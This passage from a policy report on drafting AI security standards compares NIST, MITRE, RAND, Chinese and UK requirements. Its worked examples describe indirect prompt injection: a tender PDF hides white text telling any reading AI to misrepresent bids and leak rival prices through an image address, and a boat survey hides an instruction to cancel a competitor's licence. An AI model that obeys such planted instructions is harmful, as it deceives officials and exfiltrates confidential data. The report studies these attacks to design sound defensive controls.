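NIST does not change the AC-06 requirement, which ties access to assigned tasks. In the new discussion, it asks organisations to work out the minimum access for "users, services, models, and pipelines". It also suggests giving each training pipeline and each service that runs a model its own identity, with access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

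Under the original wording, a team might run the whole system for reading job applications from one account that can read applications, add to the training data and replace the model, and argue that the account needs all of this access for its task. An attacker who took over the account through the upload page could then poison the model. If the team follows the new discussion, the part that reads applications has its own account, which can't change the model.

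NIST says only that organisations "consider" separate identities. An assessor who finds a shared account can ask about it, but may struggle to fail the organisation because the requirement hasn't changed.

RA-05 requires organisations to scan their systems for known weaknesses. The original control leaves the timing open, with scans at an "organization-defined frequency and/or randomly in accordance with organization-defined process". NIST fills this in so that organisations scan when they deploy the system, after any significant change to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals they set from a risk assessment.

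This is an improvement for a team that scans every quarter but retrains its model every week. But it is less exact than it looks, because NIST doesn't say which changes are significant and still leaves the interval blank.

NIST links RA-05 to targeted poisoning and model poisoning, but a vulnerability scanner compares software with a list of known flaws. It can find an outdated machine-learning library that would let an attacker in, but it can't tell whether someone has already poisoned the model. A reader who trusts the attack identifier could conclude that scanning is enough to protect against poisoning.

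### Whether existing catalogues are enough

Pillitteri and Vassilev expect the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for any other software. The outline fits that view, because NIST applied 11 controls it wrote for ordinary systems to predictive AI without having to change any requirements.

But a control in the catalogue doesn't help an agency that never selects it. An agency could apply the whole moderate baseline and still have no duty to test whether outsiders can extract its training data, because SC-07(10) isn't in the baseline. The six controls from outside the baseline are evidence that the usual selection is too small for AI, even if the catalogue is large enough.

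The controls didn't need rewriting also partly because NIST put new material in the discussion that accompanies them. In the discussion of SA-15(01), NIST says that models are "not expected to be deployed unless they meet" the organisation's quality metrics, which is effectively a requirement. Drafters should put such a statement in the control itself, where an assessor can enforce it, or leave it out if they don't intend it as a requirement.

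Predictive AI is also the easier test. Many of these models take numbers from a sensor or fields from a form, and the taxonomy doesn't list prompt injection among the predictive attacks. Problems begin to appear in SI-03(08), where NIST suggests checking inputs for commands much as programs check for SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programs can look for database commands because they follow a fixed grammar, but an instruction to a language model can be any sentence in any language. If NIST repeated this advice in its overlay for assistants, it would be asking for a check that nobody can perform reliably.

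NIST has not decided whether to add controls that SP 800-53 lacks, and has asked reviewers for their views. So far, the outline supports only the claim that the catalogue has a suitable heading for most attacks on predictive AI. A drafter can test whether the text under a heading is good enough by imagining an attack on an organisation that does only what the requirement says. If the attack would still work, adding to the control's discussion section won't be enough.

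### How MITRE and RAND choose controls

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), from MITRE, the non-profit organisation behind the ATLAS collection of attacks, lists 40 threats and considers each one in four parts of a system: the environment it runs in, the software platform, the model and the data. For each part, it lists the SP 800-53 controls that matter most. To protect the environment against the loss of a model, for example, it lists four, including least privilege and CM-07, which removes functions that a system doesn't need.

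The result is a set of 100 controls, with interview questions for assessors. Under AC-06, an assessor asks what permissions each plugin has and what stops a language model from having too much autonomy.

Kressel and colleagues include controls that organisations should already have; by their count, 78 of the 100 are in the moderate baseline. Their list is longer than NIST's method would produce, but an assessor can use it without trusting that the baseline is in place. They also describe the risk that remains for every threat. For insider threats, they say that the controls make misuse harder to commit and easier to notice but can't eliminate it. NIST's template would be better with a field for remaining risk.

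Although both lists draw on the same catalogue, only three of NIST's 11 worked controls are among MITRE's 100. For another four, MITRE lists the parent control but not the enhancement that NIST chose. The other four, which cover impact analysis and the work of developers, don't appear in MITRE's list in any form. The difference is largest for model poisoning, for which MITRE lists one control, on supply chains, and NIST suggests 11. MITRE also recommends access limits and continual testing in the same row, but it doesn't list a control for either.

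Anyone copying from such a table should therefore check the reasoning in each row. A few of MITRE's rows also seem to come from a particular project, since they refer to a Google document-reading product and to forms sent to the US tax authority.

RAND, an American research institute, starts from what an organisation has to protect. Its *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) lists controls for each phase of a system's life and includes a tool for deciding which to apply first. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* for the design phase has 36 entries in four groups, covering algorithms, computing power, data and people. "Baseline" means RAND's own recommended minimum, which has no official standing.

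Unlike NIST, RAND opposes separate lists of controls for different types of AI system. It argues that image classifiers and text generators face similar risks over their lifetimes and need the same basic controls. Each entry in its list is a complete instruction with a sentence on why it matters, so a small company can follow it without knowing SP 800-53. One instruction is to monitor computing facilities with cameras and keep the access logs for 90 days.

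The design list's simplicity makes it less precise about AI. It mentions prompt injection only once, as a reason to train users not to enter sensitive information. That training does nothing about instructions hidden in a document that someone else wrote. The list also repeats two controls word for word in two groups.

For an organisation that already uses SP 800-53, NIST's template is the best starting point of the three. A drafter can improve it by adding MITRE's statement of remaining risk, RAND's one-sentence reason, and an owner's name.

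### From a threat to three controls

Suppose a transport department has an assistant that answers staff questions from the documents on its shared drive. When someone asks a question, a program searches the drive for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, which NIST plans to cover in its generative overlay.

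A construction company bidding for a road contract submits its tender as a PDF. The company has added an instruction, in white text on a white page, for any AI that reads the file to describe this bid as the only one that meets the requirements and to end its answer with an image whose web address contains the rival bidders' prices.

A clerk saves the file to the shared drive. A week later, an official asks the assistant to compare the bids. The model receives the hidden text with everything else and may follow it, in which case the official reads a false comparison. When the official's screen loads the image, it also sends the prices to the company's server in the image's address. Vassilev and colleagues describe research on hidden instructions, on steering a system's answers with a single poisoned document, and on stealing data through the images a chatbot displays.

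For indirect prompt injection, Kressel and colleagues list six controls: least privilege (AC-06), review of audit records (AU-06), restrictions on who can change the system (CM-05), protection against malicious code (SI-03), system monitoring (SI-04) and input validation (SI-10). All six are in the moderate baseline, so a drafter following NIST's procedure could assume the department has them and move on.

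The department could have all six controls in place and still lose the prices. The tender passes input validation because it is a well-formed PDF, and the virus scanner finds no code in it. The company hasn't changed the system. The assistant arguably has no more access than it needs, because its task is to search the whole drive. Someone reviewing the logs would see an ordinary question and a plausible answer.

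So the drafter has to tailor them. It also helps to add SI-15, on filtering a system's output, which isn't among MITRE's 100 controls but is one of the further candidates in NIST's outline. The standard could then include these three:

1. *Access, from AC-06.* The assistant must search only those documents that the person asking may open, and must have no means of sending messages or changing records. Owner: the head of IT operations, who controls the assistant's account.
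2. *Documents, from SI-10.* The department must reduce every document from outside to its visible text before the assistant can search it. Owner: the records manager, who decides what goes into the searchable collection.
3. *Answers, from SI-15.* The assistant must not load images from, or display links to, any web address that the department has not approved. Owner: the supplier, which builds the screen that staff use.

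The access control defines "necessary" in AC-06 according to who is asking. A catering manager's question can no longer retrieve bid prices, regardless of any hidden instruction. But an official on the tender panel is allowed to open every bid, so this control does little in the case above.

The control on documents would have removed the white lettering, but not an instruction printed in visible text on page 90 of an appendix, where human readers are unlikely to notice it.

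The control on answers keeps the prices from leaking through an image or a link even after the model has followed the attacker's instructions, but the official would still get a false comparison.

The drafter could also require a filter that looks for injected instructions. Such filters are worth having, but attackers can defeat them, and Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume injection remains possible whenever a model reads untrusted material. Two of the three controls therefore limit what a successful injection can do.

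The standard should state the remaining risk as plainly as the controls: *a document from outside may still cause the assistant to give a false or one-sided answer to someone entitled to read that document.* Kressel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about this threat, because injected text can arrive from any source the organisation doesn't control. Tighter drafting won't remove the risk entirely. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports continually monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of mathematics to AI.

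A named official has to accept that risk, and it should be the one in charge of procurement rather than the head of IT, because the likely loss is a contract awarded to the wrong company. That official might accept the risk for background questions about road building but require the tender panel to read the bids themselves before scoring them.

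## Deciding how exact each requirement should be

The new control requires the transport department to reduce every outside document to its visible text. The drafter could instead have written that hidden text must never reach the assistant, or that the department must study the danger from outside documents and decide what to do about it. All three versions address the same attack, but they differ in who must find a solution, and some are much easier to check than others.

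### Four ways to write a requirement

A drafter can specify the measure to take, specify the result to achieve, require a process for managing the risk, or leave a blank for each organisation to fill in. Many controls combine these approaches.

| Form | Who works out what to do | How easily someone can check it | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the measure | The drafter, once for everyone | Easily, by looking for the measure | Fast if it depends on one product or one attack, otherwise slowly |
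| Names the result | Each organisation | Easily if a checker can observe the result, otherwise hardly at all | Slowly |
| Requires a risk process | Each organisation, again and again | Easy to see that it took place, hard to tell whether it was any good | The wording slowly, each assessment quickly |
| Leaves a blank | The drafter picks the subject, each organisation picks the value | Easily, but only against the organisation's own value | Slowly, because organisations can change the value |

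The requirement "Give every AI agent its own account" names a measure that doesn't depend on any product, so it should last for years. A checker can test it by comparing the list of agents with the list of accounts. A requirement to install a particular brand of filter might be out of date before the standard is published.

A requirement that names a result lets an organisation use whatever method is cheapest. "Nobody outside the pensions team can open a pension file through the assistant" works well because a checker can log in with an ordinary account and try. "The assistant is secure" also names a result, but nobody can observe it.

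A checker can confirm in five minutes that a risk assessment exists and is signed, but to judge whether it is right, they would need to understand the system about as well as the assessment's author does.

Requirements with blanks for agencies to fill in are easy to misuse because they look exact. An agency that has to review its AI agents' permissions "every [period]" could write in "five years" and still comply.

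### Rules and standards in law

Legal scholars have studied this choice for much longer than security agencies have. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes legal commands by when they get their content. A rule, such as a speed limit, has its content before anyone acts. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets much of its content afterwards, when a court decides whether a particular driver was going too fast. ("Standard" here means a single open-ended command, rather than a document full of requirements.)

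A lawmaker who sets a speed limit, which is a rule, has to work out in advance what speed is safe. If the law instead sets a standard, such as requiring drivers to travel at a safe speed, writing it takes less work, but every driver has to guess what is safe and every court has to work it out again. Rules are therefore better for situations that come up often, and standards for rare or varied ones, where a lawmaker would waste effort on cases that may never arise. People are also more likely to comply when they can easily find out what the law requires.

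Kaplow separates the question of how detailed a requirement is from the question of whether it is a rule. A speed limit that changes with the weather and the type of road is complicated, but it is still a rule. Drafters of security standards often confuse the two questions. "At least 90% of sampled answers must be safe" is an outcome requirement because it leaves the method open, but it is also a rule in Kaplow's sense because everyone knows the pass mark in advance.

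Thousands of organisations have to decide how staff log in, so a central agency can spare each of them from researching the question separately by writing detailed security rules. It would have less reason to write detailed rules for an AI agent that can amend fishing licences, because only a few organisations run one.

But the argument assumes that a rule stays effective for long enough to justify the cost of researching it. Attackers read published standards and adapt to them. If a standard lists phrases that a filter must block, attackers will use other phrases, and the drafter will have to pay for the research again. A rule that each agent must have its own account doesn't have this weakness, because knowing about it helps an attacker very little. Kaplow's case for rules is therefore strongest for measures that work whatever the attacker does next, and weak for those that depend on predicting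 the attack.

Deciding what a requirement means after an incident also works less well in security than on the roads. A court can often identify the driver who caused a crash and order compensation, but a department can't recall leaked medical files, and the thief is rarely brought to court. An inspector who arrives after a breach knows which weakness the attacker used, and may find it hard to believe that leaving it open ever seemed reasonable. If a drafter writes only "appropriate measures", organisations won't find out what that means until after a breach, when it is too late to help them.

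### When to require a risk process

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by the stage of an organisation's work it targets. Technology-based regulation specifies what firms must do, performance-based regulation specifies what they must achieve, and management-based regulation requires them to plan. These three types correspond closely to naming the measure, naming the result and requiring a risk process.

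A regulator can require a specific control if the organisations it regulates are alike and their technology changes little. If it can measure results cheaply, it can require a particular result instead. The case for requiring a risk process is strongest when neither condition is met.

Food safety is one example. American inspectors used to check meat by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry firms to find the points in their production where they could control contamination, set their own limit for each point, monitor it and correct any failures.

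AI security seems to meet both conditions for this approach. A chatbot, a fraud-detection model and an agent have little in common, and all of them change within months. Results are also hard to measure. A year without a known breach may mean that an organisation has good security, that nobody attacked it, or that nobody noticed a breach.

Requiring people to plan doesn't guarantee that they will do it honestly, and Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to show why. A firm that isn't required to plan will do so if the gain it expects from carrying out the plan's recommendations is greater than the cost of planning. For example, a 10% chance of finding a way to save $1 million is an expected gain of $100,000, so the firm will plan if doing so costs less than that.

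Now suppose the regulator can make firms act on what they find, and there is also a 10% chance that the firm will discover a problem that costs $2 million to fix and brings it no benefit. E(M) becomes $100,000 minus $200,000, a loss of $100,000, so the firm is better off not looking.

An AI supplier is in the same position if a standard requires it to fix every weakness its testers find but lets it decide how much testing to do. A drafter who requires fixes should therefore also require testing and specify what it must cover. Coglianese and Lazer think firms usually have too little reason to plan or to carry out their plans, so the regulator has to enforce both.

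Requiring only a plan can sometimes be enough. Massachusetts requires firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to follow the plan. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Requiring departments only to assess risk will probably achieve less in AI security. Firms can save money by using fewer chemicals, but a department rarely saves any by limiting an AI agent's access, and the people harmed by a leak are often its patients or claimants.

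Management-based regulation also assumes that firms know more about their own risks than the government does, which is less true when the risks come from attackers. A department such as a licensing office knows best what its AI agent can reach, but an agency such as the UK NCSC sees attacks on many victims and knows far more about attackers than the department could. The drafter can use both kinds of knowledge by naming the attacks that every assessment must consider and leaving the organisation to work out what each would do to its own system. Organisations should also have to repeat the assessment when a new attack appears, even if their system hasn't changed.

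Public bodies must also decide how exactly to specify the process itself. Massachusetts asks for a "good faith and reasonable effort", while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists eight matters that a chemical plant's operating procedures must cover, from first start-up to equipment inspections. Coglianese and Lazer warn that vague criteria lead to arbitrary inspections, or to inspectors who resolve every doubt in the firm's favour, while very detailed criteria remove the flexibility that justified the approach.

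The EPA also requires refresher training at least every three years, and more often if necessary, so a plant can choose its own interval within that limit. Drafters can set a similar limit whenever they leave a value for the organization to fill in.

### China's numerical requirements

China, by contrast, has written exact figures into its requirements. In February 2024 its national cyber security standards committee, SAC/TC260, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China use it to assess their services and submit the results when they register with the authorities. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China followed it with a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect in November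 2025. The national standard keeps most of the figures but moves many of them to an appendix marked "for reference".

| Subject | Figure in TC260-003 | Place in GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of training data | Reject if over 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy" | Main text |
| Model's answers | At least 90% acceptable, on at least 1,000 test questions | 90% in the main text, sample size in the appendix |
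| Training data, checked by hand | At least 96% acceptable, in a sample of at least 4,000 items | Appendix |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 98% acceptable, in a sample of at least 10% | Appendix |
| Questions the model should refuse | Refuses at least 95% of at least 300 | Appendix |
| Questions the model should answer | Refuses no more than 5% of at least 300 | Appendix |
| Bank of test questions about content | At least 2,000, with monthly updates | Appendix |
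| Library of banned keywords | At least 10,000, with weekly updates | Appendix |

Even in 2024, not all of these were binding. The pass rates were requirements, but the keyword library's size and the update intervals were recommendations, and missing a recommendation didn't affect a company's overall result.

Because the requirements are numerical, a company knows what to aim for before it spends any money, and a checker can count keywords without being an expert on AI. But companies write their own test questions, so one with an easy set will score better than one with a hard set. A company could also meet the weekly update requirement by adding a single keyword.

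Most of the figures concern content rather than cyber security. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, age discrimination and copyright infringement. The Chinese word in both titles, *anquan*, can mean "safety" or "security". None of the numbers in the table measures whether a chatbot obeys instructions hidden in web pages, so a company could meet them all with a chatbot that does.

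The 2025 standard also covers attackers, but sets no comparable numbers. Companies must regularly check models for backdoors (hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger) and monitor what goes into the model to prevent injection attacks. Assessors check the monitoring by looking for documents describing it, a plan for detecting attacks and some logs. The drafters may have had good reason not to set a pass rate here, because attackers can keep trying until they succeed. If one malicious email in ten works, an attacker can send ten, whereas a chatbot that gives ordinary users one unacceptable answer in ten still gives them nine acceptable ones.

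TC260-003 also shows how quickly an exact figure can become a burden. It required companies to take measures such as suspending service when a user entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. About 14 months later, the 2025 standard made the limit an organisation-defined parameter, telling companies to set their own number and announce it to users.

The 2024 document also allows a company to explain why it uses a different measure and offer proof that it is just as effective. But the company must still record that it "does not conform", and its overall result drops from fully to partially meeting the requirements. A drafter who wants suppliers to improve on a prescribed measure should count an improvement as fully meeting the requirement.

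### What happened to password rules

Password rules are a well-known example of exact requirements that led people to do the wrong thing. In 2003, NIST advised organisations to require a mixture of capitals, digits and symbols in passwords, and to make people change them regularly.

Requiring a mixture of character types makes passwords much harder to guess if people choose the characters at random. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lower-case letters (26 to the power of 8). If a password can use any of the 94 characters on an ordinary keyboard, there are about 6 quadrillion, or roughly 29,000 times as many. But most people put the capital at the beginning and the digit and exclamation mark at the end, so "sunshine" became "Sunshine1!" and, after the next compulsory change, "Sunshine2!". Attackers learned to try such patterns first.

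NIST reversed its password advice in 2017 in SP 800-63B, which said that organisations should not impose rules about the mixture of characters or require regular changes, but must make people change a password when there is evidence that someone has stolen it. It also told organisations to check new passwords against lists of common and stolen ones. The current revision, from 2025, changes "should not" to "shall not". It requires passwords to have at least 15 characters when they are the only thing protecting an account, and at least eight when people also use something else, such as a code from a phone.

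The original password rules lasted for 14 years in NIST's guidance, and longer in the many policies that copied them, partly because they were easy to check. Software can count symbols, and an auditor can see whether passwords expire after 90 days. Few auditors tried to find out whether an attacker could guess the passwords, which was what mattered.

NIST's minimum of 15 characters for passwords is as exact as the old rules about symbols. The new rules are better because length makes passwords harder to guess even when people are predictable, and the list of stolen passwords to reject can grow as attackers collect more. Before fixing a number, a drafter should ask how a busy person would meet it with the least effort, and whether the result would still stop an attacker.

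### Why nobody can be required to prevent prompt injection

Nobody can meet the requirement "The system must prevent prompt injection", although it is short and leaves the method open, as a good outcome requirement should.

David C, a technical director at the UK NCSC, explained the difficulty in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an attack on databases through web forms, by using parameterised queries. These fix the database command in advance and pass in the user's input purely as data, so the database never treats it as a command. A drafter can reasonably require suppliers to prevent SQL injection because a known measure prevents it.

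Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping instructions separate from data, but language models receive both as one run of text. David C notes that marking outside text as data makes prompt injection harder but doesn't stop it, and he considers it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent it.

A checker couldn't confirm that a system met the requirement either. There are endless ways to phrase an attack, so a system that blocks a thousand of them may still fail against another.

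Such a requirement can do harm. An honest supplier will refuse to sign the contract, while a less careful one will install a filter and claim to comply. The checker, who cannot test the claim, will probably check only that the filter exists. The outcome requirement then becomes a requirement to buy a filter, and the department may believe it has solved the problem. David C advises buyers to beware of products whose makers claim to "stop" prompt injection.

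The NCSC has kept to this position in 2026. In May it joined five other agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), in publishing *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies recommend filtering an agent's inputs, but say this can only "partially mitigate" many common risks. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC, in a shorter summary, describes an agent as "not ready for deployment" if an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain it.

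In further guidance issued in August, the NCSC called for sandboxing, human oversight and tight access controls (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). The NCSC also tells organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before choosing controls, and not to rely on safety features built into the model (Heaton, 2026, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*). This guidance is interim, so a drafter should check for the final version before quoting it.

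### What to require instead

As in the transport department's case, the drafter can limit what a deceived model is able to do. David C recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model's judgement, and repeats a rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's.

Suppose an AI agent in a tax office reads an email from a member of the public. Under this rule, the agent can then do only what that person could do, such as submit a form or look up their own payments. If the email contains a hidden instruction to approve a refund, the agent may try to follow it, but the tax system will block the attempt.

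A drafter who adopts the rule has to say when the agent gets its permissions back. If the agent regains them while the email is still in the text it is working from, the rule makes it no safer. The standard could require the agent to start again without the email, or to hand over to a program that accepts only a few fixed values, such as a date and an amount. The rule also makes the agent less useful to a busy office, because it can't use its full permissions after reading outside mail.

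Other limits are easier to write. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend that agents be unable to change their own permissions or alter logs, and that a person approve high-stakes actions. The NCSC's summary adds temporary credentials, which are of little use to a thief once they expire. David C suggests recording failed attempts to use tools, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right.

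A checker can test most of these limits without inventing an attack. They can log in with the agent's account, attempt the forbidden action and see whether the system refuses. If it does, the system will also refuse a deceived model that attempts the same action.

Some systems will remain too dangerous even with limits. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. A drafter can turn this into a requirement by listing the actions, such as releasing a payment, that no agent may take after reading outside text.

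### One requirement written four ways

The Ministry of Fisheries wants an agent that reads licence applications and amends licence records. An applicant could attach a survey of their boat with a hidden instruction to cancel a competitor's licence. The ministry already requires a person to approve every change, but an officer with 80 changes to approve before lunch may not notice a bad one. The drafter therefore wants a second safeguard, and could write it in any of these ways:

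1. *Name the measure.* While the agent is working on an application, its account must have access only to that applicant's licence record.
2. *Name the result.* Nothing in an application may cause a change to anyone else's licence.
3. *Require a risk process.* Before the agent starts work, and whenever it gains a new tool, the licensing office must record the worst thing a hidden instruction could make it do, the safeguards against this, and the official who accepts the remaining risk.
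4. *Leave a blank.* The licensing system must suspend the agent's account after [number] attempts in a day to open records that it has no permission to open.

The access rule is the easiest to build and check. A tester logs in as the agent, opens one application and tries to reach another boat's record. But when a family sells a boat, the agent needs both the buyer's record and the seller's, and the rule will block one of them. The office will ask for an exception, and a hurried administrator may grant access to all the records.

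A requirement that names the result still works for the sale, as long as the supplier finds another way to protect everyone else's licences. It would also still apply if the agent were completely redesigned. But it leaves more work for the supplier, and the tester has to look for every route to a licence, including the spreadsheet that staff import into the system on Fridays.

The risk process could reveal that an applicant might use a hidden instruction to remove the catch limit from their own licence, which neither the access rule nor the required result would stop. But the licensing office is keen to start using its agent, so it could describe the risk as low, have an official sign the form and carry on.

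Suspending the account helps catch an attack in progress, provided the number that triggers it is sensible. If the office chooses 10,000, the requirement has no effect. If it chooses one, anybody could disable the agent by sending an application with a hidden instruction. The drafter could set a maximum of 20 and let the office choose a lower number after a month of normal use.

The ministry would do best to make the result compulsory and publish the access rule as one accepted way of achieving it. An office that can't follow the access rule could then propose an alternative and show that it passes the same test. The risk process should be compulsory too, because someone has to look for the attacks that the drafter didn't think of.

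### A rule of thumb

Drafters should be exact about what the organisation controls, such as which records an agent can open, which actions need a person's approval and how long a credential lasts. These requirements should name a result wherever a checker can test it. Drafters should leave room for judgement about what attackers control, such as how they word an injection or disguise a poisoned file, because a precise requirement about recognising either will soon be out of date. It is better to require a risk process that covers a list of known attacks, and to update the list more often than the rest of the standard.

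The most serious objection is that this leaves the hardest work to the organisations least able to do it. A large bank can study new attacks and adjust its defences. An agency with 60 staff and a rented AI agent knows little about the model and less about the attackers, and may have nobody who could write a useful risk assessment. Several of the Irish public bodies that answered the NCSC's survey wanted a checklist, which suggests that they would rather follow imperfect instructions than work out better ones. The people who check compliance can struggle too. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 US General Accounting Office report, which found that government inspectors in meat plants typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the firms' safety plans.

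Drafters can meet much of this objection by publishing a completed risk assessment for each common type of system, with specific measures that small organisations can adopt unchanged. Most small organisations will copy the assessment word for word, so it will work much like a prescriptive rule and go out of date like one. The agency therefore needs to assign someone to keep it current, or small organisations will keep copying defences against attacks that nobody uses any more.

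## Consulting on the draft and getting it adopted

The drafter of a national standard has to ask outsiders whether the wording works, then find a body with enough authority to publish it. The UK's AI security code went through both stages. DSIT published a draft in May 2024 and, after a public consultation that changed much of the wording, a revised code in January 2025. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025. It became a European Standard that December, after a vote of national standards bodies that changed very little of the text.

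### 123 replies

DSIT based its draft on the UK NCSC's 2023 guidelines, a risk assessment and reviews of published research. It also paid for a survey of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it. According to DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, 47% of them had no security practices specific to AI. When asked whether they expected AI companies to build in particular security features, 39% said no and 33% were unsure. DSIT could therefore hardly rely on these customers to demand better security.

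DSIT planned to consult for eight weeks, according to its *Letter to the Chair of the Communications and Digital Committee* (2024), but kept the consultation open for 12. DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) reports 123 replies, 68% of them from organisations. Many came from trade associations answering for their members. Of the individuals, 44% worked in cyber security or IT and 20% were academics. Of the 72 respondents who said where their organisation had its headquarters, 54% said the UK, 26% North America, 11% Asia and 7% elsewhere in Europe. That 7% is five organisations, which is very few for a text that was to become a European Standard.

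The consultation asked people whether they supported including each of the 12 principles. Between 101 and 108 people answered for each principle, and those not shown in the table's percentages said "don't know".

| Principle in the draft, in short | For | Against | One change DSIT then made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff awareness | 90% | 5% | Dropped the six-month limit for reviewing training |
| 2. Secure design | 85% | 9% | Added a requirement to withstand attacks |
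| 3. Threat modelling | 84% | 9% | Moved a list of attackers' motives and methods to a guide |
| 4. User interactions | 84% | 8% | Refocused the principle on human oversight |
| 5. Assets | 88% | 7% | Made restoring a clean system a recommendation |
| 6. Infrastructure | 87% | 6% | Added a recovery plan for AI systems |
| 7. Supply chain | 83% | 8% | Required fresh evaluations of released models |
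| 8. Documentation | 87% | 6% | Required developers to release hashes |
| 9. Testing | 88% | 7% | Removed the mention of red teaming (simulated attacks) |
| 10. Communication with users | 87% | 7% | Made guidance for users a requirement |
| 11. Security updates | 89% | 5% | Cut a provision on regular audits |
| 12. Monitoring | 87% | 7% | Reworded the provision on logs |

These scores are nearly useless to a drafter. Few people will oppose a principle called "Secure your infrastructure", and someone who supports it may still think half the provisions under it are unworkable. The written comments were more informative, but only 27 to 65 people commented on each question. DSIT called a theme "frequently cited" if at least 15% of a question's commenters raised it, so five people were enough on the question with the fewest comments.

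DSIT also misread one important result. It asked whether the draft was detailed enough to improve security, and 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% said "don't know". DSIT describes the 45% as a majority, which is true only if the "don't knows" are excluded. Even among those who said yes and explained why, the most common request was for more detail. DSIT then gave the level of support as a reason for not adding sub-provisions. Its other reason, that it didn't want the code to be prescriptive, was better and didn't depend on the figures. Drafters can guard against this by writing down, before they open a consultation, what result would make them change the draft.

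Asking about cost didn't work either. Of the 65 organisations that answered, 62% expected the code to affect them financially or in other ways, but very few supplied the data DSIT had asked for. The department replied that good security costs less than a successful attack, but didn't estimate either cost. A drafter would learn more by asking three or four organisations to apply the draft to a real system and record the hours they spend.

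### What the consultation changed

The draft had 73 numbered provisions under 12 principles, and the final code has 72 under 13. The new principle covers what happens to data and models when an organisation passes them on or retires them, and it added an end-of-life phase to the existing phases of design, development, deployment and maintenance. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only a "should", though people often refer to all of them as requirements.

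Respondents caught some mistakes in the draft. It gave duties to "data controllers", a term that already has a different meaning in data protection law, so DSIT changed it to "data custodians". Others pointed out that some users have responsibilities too. Under the draft, end users didn't have to implement anything, but the final code requires them to protect sensitive data. DSIT rejected requests to cover ethics and bias because they were outside the code's scope.

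Four provisions show how the wording changed:

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Code, January 2025 | European Standard, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on AI security | Shall review it at least every six months | Shall review it "regularly" | As in the code |
| Restoring a "known good state" after an attack | Shall be able to | Should be able to | As in the code |
| Hashes for checking model components | Should record them | Shall release them with shared components | As in the code |
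| Logs | Should log all inputs and outputs | Shall log "system and user actions" | As in the code |

The training and restoration provisions became weaker. Operators must still write and test a recovery plan, but they no longer have to be able to restore a clean version of the system. The provision on hashes became stronger and is easy to check.

The change to logging is harder to judge. DSIT changed "should" to "shall", but operators may have less to record because the requirement now covers system and user actions instead of "inputs and outputs". Someone investigating a prompt injection needs the text that the model read, and a hidden instruction in a retrieved document is arguably neither a system action nor a user action. DSIT explains that "inputs and outputs" had confused people, but doesn't mention the change to "shall".

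Two other changes made the code worse at dealing with prompt injection. The draft required model outputs to have safeguards that used "non-AI components and processes", which is close to what David C of the NCSC recommended a year and a half later. Some respondents had misunderstood that principle and others found it burdensome, so DSIT replaced the requirement with a recommendation to make human oversight possible. At the suggestion of "a few stakeholders", the department also required developers and operators to ensure that systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Taken literally, this requirement is impossible to meet for a language model, as is a requirement to prevent prompt injection. It also seems inconsistent with the code's own warning that a higher level of risk will remain.

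DSIT tested the new wording with "close stakeholders" in industry and government but gave the public no formal chance to comment on it. A second consultation of two or three weeks, limited to provisions that were new or whose binding force had changed, might have caught the problem.

The government response is still a good model because it goes through the changes provision by provision. However, some of its provision numbers are wrong. For example, it lists the new duty to document training data as 7.3, but that duty is 8.2 in the UK government's published code. Drafters should write the list of changes last, working from the final text.

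### A short code and a long guide

To meet the demand for detail, DSIT commissioned a guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology company Kainos. Officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each version. The *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* describes the threat behind each provision, gives examples of what to do and lists further reading. With its many links, the guide is about eight times as long as the code.

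The examples cover a chatbot built on a rented model, a fraud detector, a large commercial language model and a small developer's open one. The code requires organisations to assess the business need and the security risks before they decide to create an AI system. If the chatbot only has to summarise text, Sotiropoulos suggests considering whether a simpler algorithm could do the job. Where the code requires training in secure coding, he suggests that a small firm could use code reviews and mentoring instead of a course.

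A short standard needs a companion guide like this because each provision applies to hospitals, banks and two-person software companies, which would meet it in different ways. Putting examples in a guide also keeps the standard from going out of date as quickly. For this reason, DSIT removed a provision on the peculiarities of machine learning and put its content in the guide.

But moving text to a guide makes it optional. The draft required developers to write down attackers' possible motives and routes into the system. This is now a suggestion, since organisations can meet the code in ways the guide doesn't mention. Drafters should therefore treat each move as a deletion from the standard and ask whether they would be willing to defend deleting the text.

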